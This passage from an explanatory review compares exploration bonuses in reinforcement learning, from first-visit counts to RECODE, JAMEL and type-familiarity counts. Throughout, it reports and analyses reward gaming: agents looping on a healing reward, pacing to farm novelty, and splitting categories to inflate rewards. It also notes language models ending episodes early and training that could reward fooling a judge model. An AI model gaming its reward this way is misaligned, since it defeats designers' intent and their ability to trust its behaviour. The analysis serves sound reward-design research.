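| Agent, 0.05 per coordinate | 1.04 | 4% | 3,284 |
| Agent, no coordinate reward | 0.00 | 0% | 35 |

Without the coordinate reward, the agent barely left its starting point, although it could still earn all the other rewards. Most of those rewards are outside the starting town, and random button presses rarely take the agent out of it.

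With a reward of 0.05 per new coordinate instead of 0.005, the agent neglected almost everything except exploration. Pleines and colleagues report that it even avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. It did so because one event was then worth only 40 new coordinates instead of 400, and walking to 40 new tiles can easily take less time than winning a difficult battle.

Oddly, the agent with the larger reward visited fewer coordinates, which the rules for episode length may explain. An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 steps and gains 2,048 for every completed event. Pleines and colleagues chose this rule because the many copies of the game they run in parallel would otherwise all restart at the same time. The agent would then train on very similar data for long stretches and could forget what it had learned about other parts of the game.

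The rule also gives agents more time to walk around when they complete more events. If the evaluation games followed it too, the agent that avoided battles had much shorter episodes. That agent also had almost no incentive to complete events for the extra time. Its discount factor was 0.997, which reduces a reward 3,000 steps away to about 0.01% of its value, and the extra steps come at the end of an episode that lasts at least 10,240 steps.

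Episode length also complicates the comparison with humans. People finished all seven milestones in about 16,800 steps on average. In the runs where the standard agent reached Cerulean City, the site of the second gym, it needed about 25,300 steps to get there, and it could keep visiting new coordinates afterward. Its total of 4,275 coordinates may partly reflect this extra time. Even so, people completed every milestone with fewer than half as many coordinates, so the agent didn't fall short because it visited too little of the map.

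The healing reward led to the kind of loop that a first-visit count prevents. The agent earns 2.5 times the fraction of health that a Pokémon regains, and loses nothing when the Pokémon's health falls. Restoring half of one Pokémon's health earns 1.25, as much as visiting 250 new coordinates, and the agent can earn that reward again after every injury.

Agents that started with Bulbasaur, a Pokémon that can drain health from its opponent, learned to exploit the healing reward. They fought wild Zubats, which can also drain health, so each side kept healing itself and the battles were almost endless. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and never reached Cerulean City. When the researchers removed the healing reward, Bulbasaur agents reached the city in 26% of episodes.

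Removing this reward was not a general solution. Without it, the standard agent's average fell from 4.19 to 3.94 milestones, even though the agent visited 5,637 coordinates, more than any other version. It had stopped using the healing centres, so after a defeat it restarted in its home town and had to walk all the way back.

### Effects on trained behaviour

A bonus for new places can also change what the agent does after it has learned the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* notes that the NovelD bonus is not potential-based, so it is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

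In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured this change for several curiosity rewards, including the graded count 1/√N. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys, and mostly chose maps that agents can learn without a bonus, which gave them ordinary behaviour to compare against.

They ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps and recorded how much of that time it spent on each tile. They then added up the differences from an agent trained with no bonus. The result is 0 if both agents divide their time identically and 2 if they have no tiles in common, so half the score is the share of time they spend differently. For the graded count, the scores were:

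| Map | Difference from no bonus (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Small map with a locked door | 0.40 |
| Empty room | 0.42 |
| Red and blue doors | 0.50 |
| Four rooms | 0.62 |

The agents therefore spent between 20% and 31% of their time differently. Some of the change was useful. On the map with red and blue doors, which the agent has to open in the right order, the count-based agent learned the task in all ten runs, while the agent without a bonus failed in two. On a larger map with a locked door, the count-based agent learned the task in four runs out of ten, and the agent without a bonus learned it in none.

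But the count-based agents kept exploring when they no longer needed to. On the small map with a locked door, they visited the edges of the room and took several routes to the key. In the empty room, most of the extra exploration came late in training, after they had found a good route to the goal. In the four rooms, they earned slightly less task reward than agents without a bonus.

The square-root bonus shrinks slowly, which may contribute to this. With β = 1, the value used on three of the five maps, a state still earns 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. A rarely visited corner can therefore keep attracting the agent long after it has learned the task. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues expect the effect to disappear with enough training, because the bonus keeps shrinking.

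The difference scores don't measure harm, because the agents without a bonus had not always found the best route and a different one could be better. The scores also don't show how much two agents trained without a bonus would differ from each other, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs.

The researchers also tested a version of the count adjusted to guarantee that the bonus doesn't change the best policy. On three of the four maps, the agent trained with this version behaved less like the no-bonus agent than the one trained with the ordinary count did. As with potential-based shaping, training may still fail to find the best policy.

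### Coverage and what it leaves out

A first-visit count is a good measure of coverage, the share of an area that the agent has reached, but it depends on a reliable way to recognise places. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the graded count gave the best exploration of the four curiosity rewards they tested when agents received a simple description of the grid, but performed much worse when agents received images. Hou and colleagues add that counting becomes inefficient where observations are complex and partly random, because they rarely repeat exactly.

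Rewarding coverage can be useful even when the designer cares about something else. *Deep Curiosity Search* suggests that an agent crossing sand and concrete to reach new tiles may need to learn to walk differently on each. In Seaquest, where points come from shooting submarines and rescuing divers, the tile reward nearly doubled the median score, from 1,791 to 3,443. The researchers suspect that visiting every part of the screen taught the agent to steer better, but they did not test this.

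A tile count ignores what is on the tile. It gives the same reward whether the tile has a well, the hundredth stone or nothing on it, and no reward for doing anything there. One quest in Pokémon Red requires the player to complete three simple interactions in the right order without leaving a house. In a version of the experiment with faster text and no battle animations, 71% of agents reached the house but only 19% completed the quest.

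Of the agents with a built-in memory, 48% completed this quest, compared with 11% of the standard agents. The agents with memory visited 2,534 coordinates on average, about 40% fewer than the standard agents.

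## New memories: paying for experiences unlike those already stored

When an agent sees only pictures, a first-visit count would reward nearly every step, because even a small turn of the camera changes almost every pixel. A new-memory count replaces the exact match with a measure of resemblance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. This conversion is the feature function φ.
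2. Compare the embedding with those already in the store.
3. Give a reward if nothing in the store is close enough, or a reward that shrinks as the match gets closer.
4. Add the embedding to the store.

### Episodic curiosity

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) treats two observations as close if the agent could get from one to the other in a few steps, however different they look. A program could calculate this exactly from a complete map, but the agent doesn't have one, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate it.

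A network is trained on pairs of observations recorded during the agent's walk. Pairs a few steps apart (five, in the main version) are examples of "close", and pairs much further apart are examples of "far". The trained network gives any two observations a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means close.

The store is empty at the start of each episode. At every step, the program scores the current observation against everything in the store and combines the scores into one similarity value. The highest score would be the natural choice, but one mistaken score could then cancel a reward, so the researchers use the 90th percentile. The reward is

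scale × (shift − similarity)

With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0.5, an observation with a similarity of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.4, and one with a similarity of 0.9 gets -0.4. The program stores an observation only if its reward exceeds a threshold, which was zero in the experiments. If it stored every observation, the previous one would always be one step away, so nothing would count as new.

The shift also affects whether the agent benefits from a long episode. At 0.5, an agent among familiar views loses reward at every step and could gain by ending the episode early, as the language models did by walking into the water. Savinov and colleagues prefer a shift of 1 when episodes can vary in length, because the reward then never falls below zero.

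The grid example shows how this count differs from a first-visit count. Suppose the distances are exact, the start tile is in the store, and the agent earns 1 whenever it is more than two steps from every stored tile. Pacing earns nothing. In 21 moves, the tour earns 6 and the sweep earns 4, although both enter the same number of new tiles. The sweep earns nothing in the second row, because every tile there is within two steps of a tile it stored in the first. The rule therefore gives more reward for spreading out than for filling in gaps.

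Savinov and colleagues tested the method in 3D mazes, with a new maze in every episode. Reaching the goal earned the agent 10 points and moved it to a random location to look for the goal again. The table gives averages over 30 runs for a version in which the agent never starts in the same room as the goal, and for a separate test that gave no task reward and measured how much area the agent covered.

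| Agent | Points from goals | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 8.6 | 191 |
| Bonus for prediction errors (ICM) | 11.2 | 72 |
| Episodic curiosity | 24.7 | 475 |
| Episodic curiosity, network retrained during learning | 40.5 | 472 |
| First-visit count of true positions | 54.3 | 796 |

The last agent got a bonus based on its exact coordinates, which the others did not use. So in these mazes, a first-visit count worked better when the designer could read the agent's position, and the new-memory count was a good substitute when only pictures were available.

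The results depended heavily on how the network measured closeness. Replacing only the part that compares embeddings with a simple formula cut the area covered from 475 to 48, well below the result with no bonus. A network trained on a level with a single room did no better in the mazes, at 43.

Rewarding distance in steps can also encourage the agent to go somewhere uninteresting. *Go Beyond Imagination* (Fu, Peng and Lee, 2023) gives the example of an empty dead end. Episodic curiosity rewards the agent for walking to the end because it is many steps from anything in the store, even though the agent could predict everything it will find there. The paper's method also stores the states it predicts the agent could reach, so the agent gets no extra reward for the walk.

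### Never Give Up

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the distance between embeddings instead of the number of steps. It trains the embedding by having a network predict, from two consecutive observations, which action the agent took between them. Details that don't help with this prediction, such as pedestrians whose movements don't depend on the agent's actions, tend to drop out of the embedding.

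The program stores the embedding of every observation in the episode. To calculate the reward for a new embedding x, it finds the nearest stored embeddings and gives each one, y, a similarity

K(x, y) = ε / (d²(x, y)/d_m² + ε)

where d is the distance between the two, d_m² is a running average of squared distances to near neighbours, and ε is 0.001. The function K is called a kernel. It equals 1 for an identical memory and about 0.001 for one at the typical distance. The episodic reward is

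1 / (√(sum of the similarities) + 0.001)

The sum approximates a visit count, so this reward is close to the graded reward 1/√N. With ten neighbours, all at the typical distance, the reward is 9.9. It drops to about 1 if one of the ten is identical to the new embedding, and to 0.5 if four are.

Ten similarities add up to at most 10, so this formula alone always gives a reward of at least 0.32, however often the agent has been there. The full algorithm therefore sets the reward to zero when the similarity passes a chosen maximum.

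The store empties after every episode, but a second component keeps a longer record. The program multiplies the episodic reward by

min(max(α, 1), 5)

where α is a lifelong novelty factor based on a method called random network distillation (RND). One neural network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to reproduce its output. The second network makes large errors on unfamiliar images and smaller ones as they become familiar. If the error is at or below its running average, α is at most 1 and the episodic reward stays the same. An error two standard deviations above average gives α = 3 and triples the reward.

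The factor can raise a reward but never lower it, so a place the agent has visited in thousands of earlier episodes still yields its full episodic reward. This keeps the agent exploring throughout training, which gives the method its name, but it also means the agent never stops exploring on its own to focus on the task. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore train one network to follow 32 policies with different weights on the bonus, from zero to 0.3, and use the zero-weight policy to play for points. On the game Pong, the 32-policy version scored 19.6, while a version with a single exploratory policy scored −9.4.

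The full method averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where earlier methods had not scored above zero without human demonstrations or similar help. On Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged 10,400 points with the lifelong factor and 3,000 without it.

### RECODE

A store that holds every observation from every episode would soon become too large. RECODE, the method in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues, 2023), keeps a persistent record by grouping similar observations into clusters. It stores the centre of each cluster and an approximate count of visits to it. The Atari version has room for 50,000 clusters.

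For each new embedding, the program first calculates an approximate visit count:

N = sum over nearby clusters of (1 + cluster count) × similarity

The reward is 1/(√N + 0.01), which the program then rescales to a standard size. Before rescaling, the reward is about 0.1 for an observation at the centre of a lone cluster with a count of 99, and 100 for an observation with no cluster nearby.

The program then updates the store. If the observation is close to a cluster, that cluster's count rises by 1 and its centre shifts slightly towards the observation. If not, the program starts a new cluster with a probability of 0.05, and otherwise adds the observation to the nearest existing one. An unusual observation therefore has to occur about 20 times, on average, before it gets its own cluster. Each new cluster replaces an old one, usually one with a low count, and the old cluster's count passes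 to its nearest neighbour.

This one record replaces both the episodic store and the lifelong factor in Never Give Up. Saade and colleagues tested each method with the same underlying agent. RECODE solved both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, while a purely episodic memory could not solve the first and RND alone could not solve the second. RECODE was also the first agent to reach the end screen of Pitfall!, and it did better than people on six of eight 3D tasks in which the agent must find and use objects to reach an apple.

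### Time stamps

All of these methods can reward pacing if the embedding contains something that changes by itself. Suppose each record in the grid example includes the current move number, and two records match only if they are identical. When the pacing agent returns to (1,1) after two moves, the new record has a 2 where the old one had a 0, so the program stores it as a new memory. Forty moves of pacing then earn a reward of 40, as they did under the movement count.

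Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a game that creates this problem without a clock. In Random Disco Maze, every piece of wall changes to a random colour at every step, so the agent practically never sees the same picture twice. With an untrained, random embedding, the agent learned to avoid the walls, which end the episode. It did not learn to explore, because moving back and forth between two positions gave it a new embedding each time. When the embedding was trained to predict actions, it ignored the colours, and the agent followed each branch of the maze as far as it could before backtracking to the next.

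Pitfall! shows a countdown timer on the screen. The trained embedding can filter it out, but RND works on the raw image. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest the timer as one reason why the lifelong factor did not help much on this game. Their other two possible explanations are that many rooms look alike and that agents trained with RND tend to linger near danger. With a single policy, the agent averaged 15,200 points without the factor and 9,400 with it, though the scores varied widely over only three runs.

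A visible clock could also mislead episodic curiosity. The network learns from the number of steps between two observations in the agent's walk, which may be much more than the shortest distance between them. An agent that paces for 40 moves ends up where it began, but its first and last observations are 40 steps apart in the recording. If both observations include a clock, the network can predict that number by subtracting one time from the other. With a limit of five steps, pacing would earn a reward about every sixth move. Savinov and colleagues removed all on-screen displays from the images, so their main experiments do not test this.

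### The noisy-TV problem

The television showing static, described earlier, has the same effect as a time stamp. An agent that watches it for 40 steps collects 40 new memories, which is an example of the noisy-TV problem. *Curiosity in Hindsight*, by Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, proposes separating novelty that learning can remove from noise that it can't. Rewards for learning progress follow a similar idea.

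Savinov and colleagues imagine an agent in a maze with a television and a remote control that switches it to a random picture. Under their rule, changing the channel should earn nothing, because each new picture is only one step from the last. Their mazes accidentally included a similar distraction, a weapon that changed the agent's view in hard-to-predict ways when fired. The agent with a bonus for prediction errors kept firing until it ran out of ammunition, but the agent with episodic curiosity did not. When the researchers removed the weapon, the first agent still covered little ground, apparently because it got stuck close to walls with varied textures.

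They also tested the problem directly by filling a quarter of the agent's view with random pictures. In some versions, the agent could switch between 3, 10 or 30 animal pictures. In others, the screen showed static, which changed either by itself or when the agent pressed a button. These are the average points from goals in an easier version of the maze task:

| Agent | No screen | 3 pictures | 30 pictures | Static | Static on request |
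|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 27.0 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Bonus for prediction errors (ICM) | 23.8 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Episodic curiosity | 26.2 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| First-visit count of true positions | 56.7 | 37.7 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

The screen made the task harder for every agent, including the one with no bonus, so the falling scores alone don't show that the agents were watching television. Episodic curiosity still beat the first two agents in every version with a screen. But it did worse with 30 pictures than with 3, and with 30 it lost about half its score, while the first-visit count lost about a third. The type of screen made almost no difference to the first-visit count, as expected of a reward that depends only on position. The network's estimate of distance therefore seems to protect the agent only partly from the screen.

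Never Give Up and RECODE both rely on the embedding to remove noise. Saade and colleagues tested them on a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a block of random static attached to every frame. Never Give Up's score fell considerably, while RECODE's average stayed about the same, although its runs varied more. Both methods used the same kind of embedding, so the difference comes from what else they measure. Saade and colleagues attribute Never Give Up's drop to its RND factor.

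RECODE uses a coin flip to limit how often it starts new clusters, which keeps static from filling the store. But it calculates the reward before the flip, so any static that got through the embedding would earn the maximum reward every time, whether or not the program stored it.

The static in this test also changed regardless of what the agent did. A television that the agent controls with a remote is harder to filter out. Training an embedding to identify the agent's last action favors keeping information about the picture, because a change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button. Neither paper tests this case.

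The same filter can remove too much. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that some actions take more than one step to have a visible effect, which an embedding trained on consecutive observations may miss. Saade and colleagues add that the prediction task is often too easy, because a network can identify an action from how one small object shifts. For their 3D tasks, they hid parts of a longer sequence of observations and actions and trained the embedding to fill the gaps. This improved both methods, and RECODE still performed better.

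### Forgetting

If the program deletes a memory, the experience counts as new again. Suppose the agent in the grid example has a store with room for only three tiles, and the program always deletes the oldest. If the agent walks around a square of four tiles, the program deletes the memory of each tile just before the agent returns to it, so forty moves earn a reward of 40.

Never Give Up deletes its oldest memories in this way once the store is full, so a long enough loop could earn a large reward on every lap. Episodic curiosity replaces a random memory instead. In a store of 200, a memory has about a 37% chance of surviving the next 200 additions, so part of an old route usually remains familiar. The method also saves space by storing only observations that earned a reward. Savinov and colleagues found that the size of the store made little difference. The agents covered an area of 447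 with a store of 100 memories and 452 with a store of 500.

RECODE gradually forgets old visits by design. In the Atari version, the program multiplies all the cluster counts by 0.999 with every new observation, so a cluster with no new visits loses half its count after about 700 observations. The term 1 + cluster count limits the effect. Even when the count is almost zero, an exact match still gives an N of at least 1 and a reward below 1 before rescaling, compared with 100 for an observation with no cluster nearby. The experience counts as fully new again only if the program replaces the cluster, which is more likely once the count is low. Many clusters lasted a long time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the most common age was around two million steps, or hundreds of episodes.

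RECODE deliberately forgets because the embedding changes during training. An old cluster may end up in a region that no observation maps to any more, where it takes up space without being used. When Saade and colleagues turned the fading off, performance dropped significantly, especially in Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. With a fully trained, frozen embedding, the agent did about as well without fading. Some false novelty is therefore unavoidable when RECODE learns the embedding while exploring.

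### Lasting memory in realistic buildings

In *Remember to be Curious*, Goli, Kerr and colleagues (2026) studied how forgetting affects exploration. They trained a simulated drone in 800 scanned indoor scenes, with no task reward. The drone saw ordinary camera images and could move forward, turn left or right, or pause.

As the drone flies, a separate program builds a 3D model of what the drone has seen. Before adding each new view, the program uses the model to predict the camera image. It then blurs the predicted and actual images to remove fine detail and compares them. If they differ by more than a threshold, the drone earns a reward of 0.5. Otherwise the reward is close to zero. The 3D model serves as the store of memories, and a view counts as new if the model cannot yet reproduce it.

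The researchers varied two kinds of memory separately. One is the world model that determines the reward, and the other is the drone's own memory of the episode, which it uses to choose where to go.

Goli and colleagues first replaced the 3D model with the prediction network from ICM. The drone ended up spinning in place or getting stuck against obstacles. They explain that this kind of network learns slowly throughout training and does not record a new view at once. It can keep making errors about a room the drone has just left, so the drone can return and earn the reward again. When they used the 3D model but limited it to the last 64 images, the drone roamed only near its starting area.

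Even with a lasting 3D model, the drone explored less when its own memory was limited to 1, 4 or 16 images. The reward for returning to a familiar room was already close to zero in these runs, but the drone's memory did not show that it had been there before. Similarly, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that agents explore better when given their own visit counts.

With both kinds of memory, the drone saw an average of 56.5% of reachable surfaces in unfamiliar buildings after 256 steps, compared with 52.7% for the best of the rival map-building methods, which used a depth sensor. After 1,024 steps, the lead had shrunk to 0.3 percentage points (74.9% against 74.6%), so the comparison with shorter memories is more informative.

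The method assumes that nothing in the building moves. The picture on a working television would keep differing from the 3D model's prediction, so the drone could keep earning rewards for looking at it. The experiments do not test this. During training, the method also needs exact camera positions and depth measurements, although the trained drone can fly without them.

### JAMEL and a record the agent cannot lose

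A designer can avoid the problem of forgetting by keeping the record of discoveries outside the agent. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes JAMEL, a system that does this for language-model agents exploring web applications by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms.

Tian and colleagues argue that novelty has to be persistent, meaning that a state never counts as new again once the agent has reached it. Otherwise, the agent could keep earning rewards by cycling through a few states without exploring. They therefore base the reward on the application's code. The browser records which lines, branches, statements and functions have run. A step earns 1 if it runs any code that has not run before, and 0 otherwise. Invalid actions also earn 0.

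The record persists when the browser returns to the application's start page for a new episode. Rewards therefore become rarer as the easy discoveries run out, and the agent has to find longer sequences of actions to earn more.

The agent's memory is separate from this record. A language model with 2 billion parameters compresses each past observation and action into a single vector. A second model, with 7 billion parameters, receives all these vectors along with the current page and chooses the next action. If the compression loses information, the agent may repeat itself, but it will not earn a second reward for doing so. By contrast, episodic curiosity, Never Give Up and RECODE compute the reward from a memory that itself loses information.

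So far, JAMEL has learned by imitating behaviour selected using the reward, not by maximising the reward. Tian and colleagues had a general-purpose language model explore 86 web applications. They kept each episode up to the last step that ran new code and discarded episodes that never did. They then trained JAMEL to choose the same actions as in the remaining 24,000 samples. An agent trained to maximise the reward might find ways to exploit it that these experiments could not reveal.

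JAMEL was tested on 10 applications not used in its training, with 50 steps in each. The score is the average number of steps that ran new code.

| Agent | Model | Score (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, text and screenshots | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20.9 |
| JAMEL | JAMEL-9B | 20.7 |
| ReAct, text only | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.9 |
| MAI-UI | MAI-UI-8B | 8.4 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 5.9 |

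JAMEL scored more than twice as much as the two small rivals and about the same as the agents based on Gemini, a closed model from Google. The Gemini agents kept their full history as text. The better one used about 46,500 tokens of input per step, compared with 2,100 for JAMEL.

Tian and colleagues think the small rivals stalled because they drop or shorten older parts of their history. Training may also be a reason, since JAMEL learned from examples of successful exploration on the same benchmark, while the rivals are general systems for operating apps. The paper does not compare JAMEL with a version that has no long-term memory, or with one trained on a record that resets, so it argues for persistence without testing it in an experiment.

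JAMEL still got stuck at times. In the shopping app Pinduoduo, it went long stretches without a discovery, often because it kept clicking on parts of the page behind an open pop-up. In the video app Youku and the fitness app Keep, every agent's discoveries levelled off early, probably because there was little left to find.

Tracking which code has run is also a coarser way to measure novelty than comparing pictures or positions. A click that triggers one new line earns the same reward as one that opens a new section of the application. If two product pages run the same code, the second earns nothing, even though its text and images are new, because both count as the same kind of page.

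## Newly familiar types: paying once for each kind of thing learned

JAMEL's reward gives the agent 1 for the first page of a kind, even if the agent leaves it immediately. A newly-familiar-type count gives 1 when the agent has met k distinct instances of a type, and nothing for earlier or later instances.

### The rule

The count has three parts. A classifier, c, returns the type of whatever the agent has just met, such as "stone". A second function returns which stone it is. Nothing moves in the grid example, so position is enough to tell instances apart. A memory stores the distinct instances of each type met so far.

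```
before training:
    for every type: seen[type] = empty set

at each step:
    reward = 0
    if the agent meets a thing x:
        type = c(x)
        id = which instance x is
        if id is not in seen[type]:
            add id to seen[type]
            if seen[type] now has exactly k members:
                reward = 1
```

The program checks the size of the set only after adding a new member. If it checked at every encounter, an agent that had met two stones could step on and off the second one and earn a reward of 1 each time, because the set would still have exactly two members.

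On the 21-move tour of the grid, with k = 2, the rewards fall on moves 5, 11 and 16:

| Move | Thing met | Instances of that type so far | New-memory reward | Newly-familiar-type reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Stone | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Tree | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | Tree | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | Mushroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | Well | 1 | 1 | 0 |

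Suppose the grid has a seventh stone at (10,5), which the tour crosses on move 19. If every object looks different, the agent forms a new memory of this stone, and the new-memory count rises from 7 to 8. The agent already knows stones, so the count of familiar types stays at 3, however many more stones it finds.

Lang, Toussaint and Kersting (2012), in *Exploration in Relational Domains for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical reason to treat objects this way. They imagine a new household robot that has to explore a home. Once it has opened one or two water taps in bathrooms, it should give other taps a lower priority, including those in the kitchen. A robot that treats every new object as a new situation is unlikely to finish exploring in a reasonable time. In their method, visiting one state also raises the familiarity of related states, and the robot uses these shared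 counts to judge how far to trust its model of the world.

As with first visits, the agent may need to see the record to know what is still worth looking for. This record is much smaller than a record of tiles. The grid's 12 things give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of met and unmet, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for the tiles.

Published bonuses for kinds of things mostly reward first or rare sightings, not reaching a familiarity threshold. The closest precedent for the threshold gives no reward for reaching it. The arguments below about choosing k and inflating the count, except those with a cited source, therefore rest on the definition and the invented grid.

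### Choosing k

With k = 1, a type counts as familiar after a single glimpse. With a higher threshold, the agent is more likely to have met the variety within a type before it earns the reward. Suppose a fifth of all mushrooms are poisonous. The agent has a 20% chance of having met a poisonous one after one mushroom, 36% after two, 67% after five and 89% after ten.

A higher threshold also rules out types that have too few instances, and it can reverse which behaviour earns more:

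| k | Types that could become familiar | Tour (21 moves) | Sweep (40 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 3, the tour earns nothing because it meets only two stones, two trees and two mushrooms, while the sweep still earns 1 for its stones. A designer who raised the threshold from 2 to 3 to demand more thorough knowledge would therefore reward the agent for staying among the stones.

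Some older algorithms use statistics to set the threshold for familiarity. R-max sorts states into known and unknown, and plans as if unknown states gave the maximum reward. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) explains that a state becomes known when the agent has visited it often enough to estimate precisely what happens there. According to *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), the required number of visits comes from general bounds for reaching high certainty about the model.

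Leffler, Littman and Edmunds (2007), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Relocatable Action Models*, applied this idea to types. Their algorithm, RAM-Rmax, pools experience from all states of the same type. Until the agent has tried an action M times on a type, the algorithm assumes that the action gives the maximum reward there, which leads the agent to try it. After M samples, the algorithm uses an estimate based on experience instead. Reaching the threshold therefore removes this incentive to try the action and does not itself produce a reward.

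In a test on a small grid, where 69 states fell into 16 types according to the walls around them, RAM-Rmax began to follow the best policy after 50 to 60 runs. Ordinary R-max took 260 to 270 because it had to learn about each state separately. In a second test, a Lego robot drove around a room with a floor of wood and cloth. With RAM-Rmax, it needed four samples (M = 4) of each of its three actions on each surface, and it collected all 24 in its first run. R-max was still exploring after 50 runs. The robot result comes from a single experiment.

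The theory gives a value for M of roughly

l / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

where l is the number of possible outcomes of an action and ε sets how close to the best policy the agent must come. With five outcomes, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is five million samples. Leffler and colleagues used 5 in the grid, after informal experiments, and 4 with the robot. They did not discount in either case, and the formula has no finite value without discounting. It shows that a threshold should rise with the number of possible outcomes and the precision required, but it does not supply a practical number.

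A designer could also spread the reward out. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that many exploration methods try to make the agent visit each state several times, and that one way to encourage this is a reward that decays over visits. For types, the program could give 1/k for each of the first k instances, so that a fully familiar type still earns 1 in total. At k = 3, the tour would earn 7/3, or about 2.3, and the sweep would earn 1. The agent gets feedback sooner, and the sudden reversal at k = 3 disappears, but the agent can now earn as much from seeing one instance of each of three types as from becoming fully familiar with one type.

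### Repeated contact and one-of-a-kind things

If the program counts encounters instead of distinct instances and k = 2, the agent can make stones count as familiar after meeting only one. It steps onto the stone at (1,3) on move 2, steps off on move 3 and returns on move 4. This loop earns 1 only once, so it does less damage than a loop under the movement count. But the agent can do the same with every type it finds, so the threshold delays each reward without adding knowledge.

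Storing distinct instances fixes this, but the program has to tell instances apart. Identifying them by position works only if they stay where they are. An agent that can carry a stone could put it down on another tile, where it would count as a second instance. Identifying the stone by its appearance prevents this, but two similar stones may then count as one, and one stone may count as two when the light changes.

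RAM-Rmax counts samples, not distinct instances. This is reasonable for its purposes because it assumes that all states of a type respond to an action in the same way, so four drives over one patch of cloth are as informative as one drive over each of four patches. The number of distinct instances matters when members of a type differ, as the mushrooms do.

Requiring distinct instances also gives the agent no incentive to approach the grid's only well. The designer could set the threshold for each type to k or the number of instances in the world, whichever is smaller. The tour would then earn 4. But the designer would need to know how many instances of each type exist, which is rarely possible in a world that still needs exploring.

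Another solution is to count different experiences of one thing, such as looking into the well and drawing water from it, as separate instances. The designer then has to decide which experiences are different enough, and a loose rule would again reward repeated contact with the same thing. Encounters a long time apart could also count as separate, but this would only slow the repetition down.

### Who sets the categories

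An agent that controls its own categories can earn more by dividing them. With k = 2, it could split the six stones into three types of two and earn 3 instead of 1. If a stone can belong to several types, the agent could make every pair a type and earn 15. If it can invent new names at any time, and each new name starts with an empty set, it can earn an unlimited amount.

The obvious remedy is to freeze the classifier before training and keep it out of the agent's control. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does something similar for a language model learning to reason. The model earns a bonus for correct answers whose reasoning is improbable under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If the bonus were measured against the current model instead, the target would drift towards whatever the model was already doing well, and the bonus would become a weaker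 signal for diversity.

A fixed classifier can't identify kinds of thing that its designer left out. If the program puts them all into a type called "other", then fences, bridges and ladders share one set and earn a total reward of 1. The designer could add types later, but would have to relabel the old records. Otherwise, the agent could earn rewards again for things it already knows, under their new type names.

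A more flexible option is to have a separate, stronger model do the grouping. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve problems in several different ways. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. A larger model, which was not itself being trained, grouped them by strategy and ignored differences in wording, variable names and algebraic layout. Two solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 that use the quadratic formula belong in the same group, even if one shows more steps. Factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different strategy.

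Hu and colleagues multiply the training signal for each solution by 1/f^α, where f is the number of solutions in its group and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, four correct solutions that use the quadratic formula each get a quarter of the usual signal, so together they get as much as a single correct solution that uses factoring. The method therefore comes close to giving one reward per kind, but it starts over with every set of eight solutions and keeps no record of which strategies the model has already learned.

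A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was tested on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts, averaged over attempt limits from 1 to 64, was 11.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 16.0% with the new weighting. The judge for that model had 72 billion parameters and had to read all eight solutions to every training problem. Training could also reward the model for fooling the judge, since making four versions of one solution look like four strategies would quadruple their combined signal.

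Even an accurate set of categories helps only if what an agent learns about one member carries over to the others. Leffler and colleagues prove that knowing every state's type is not enough. In their worst case, an agent that knows the types but not where each outcome leads still needs on the order of mn² steps to find the goal, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. That is as slow as having no types at all. An agent that knows both needs on the order of mnk steps, where k is the number of types. With 1,000 states, four actions and three types, these expressions come to 4 million and 12,000.

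### Wavering labels

An object detector may label the same object a chair from one side and a couch from the other. Such inconsistency is usually a fault, but *Semantic Curiosity for Active Visual Learning* (Chaplot, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) rewards a simulated robot for finding it. The robot explores buildings to collect images for training an object detector. As it moves, a program marks on a map which classes the current detector has reported at each location. The reward is proportional to the number of new combinations of class and location on the map.

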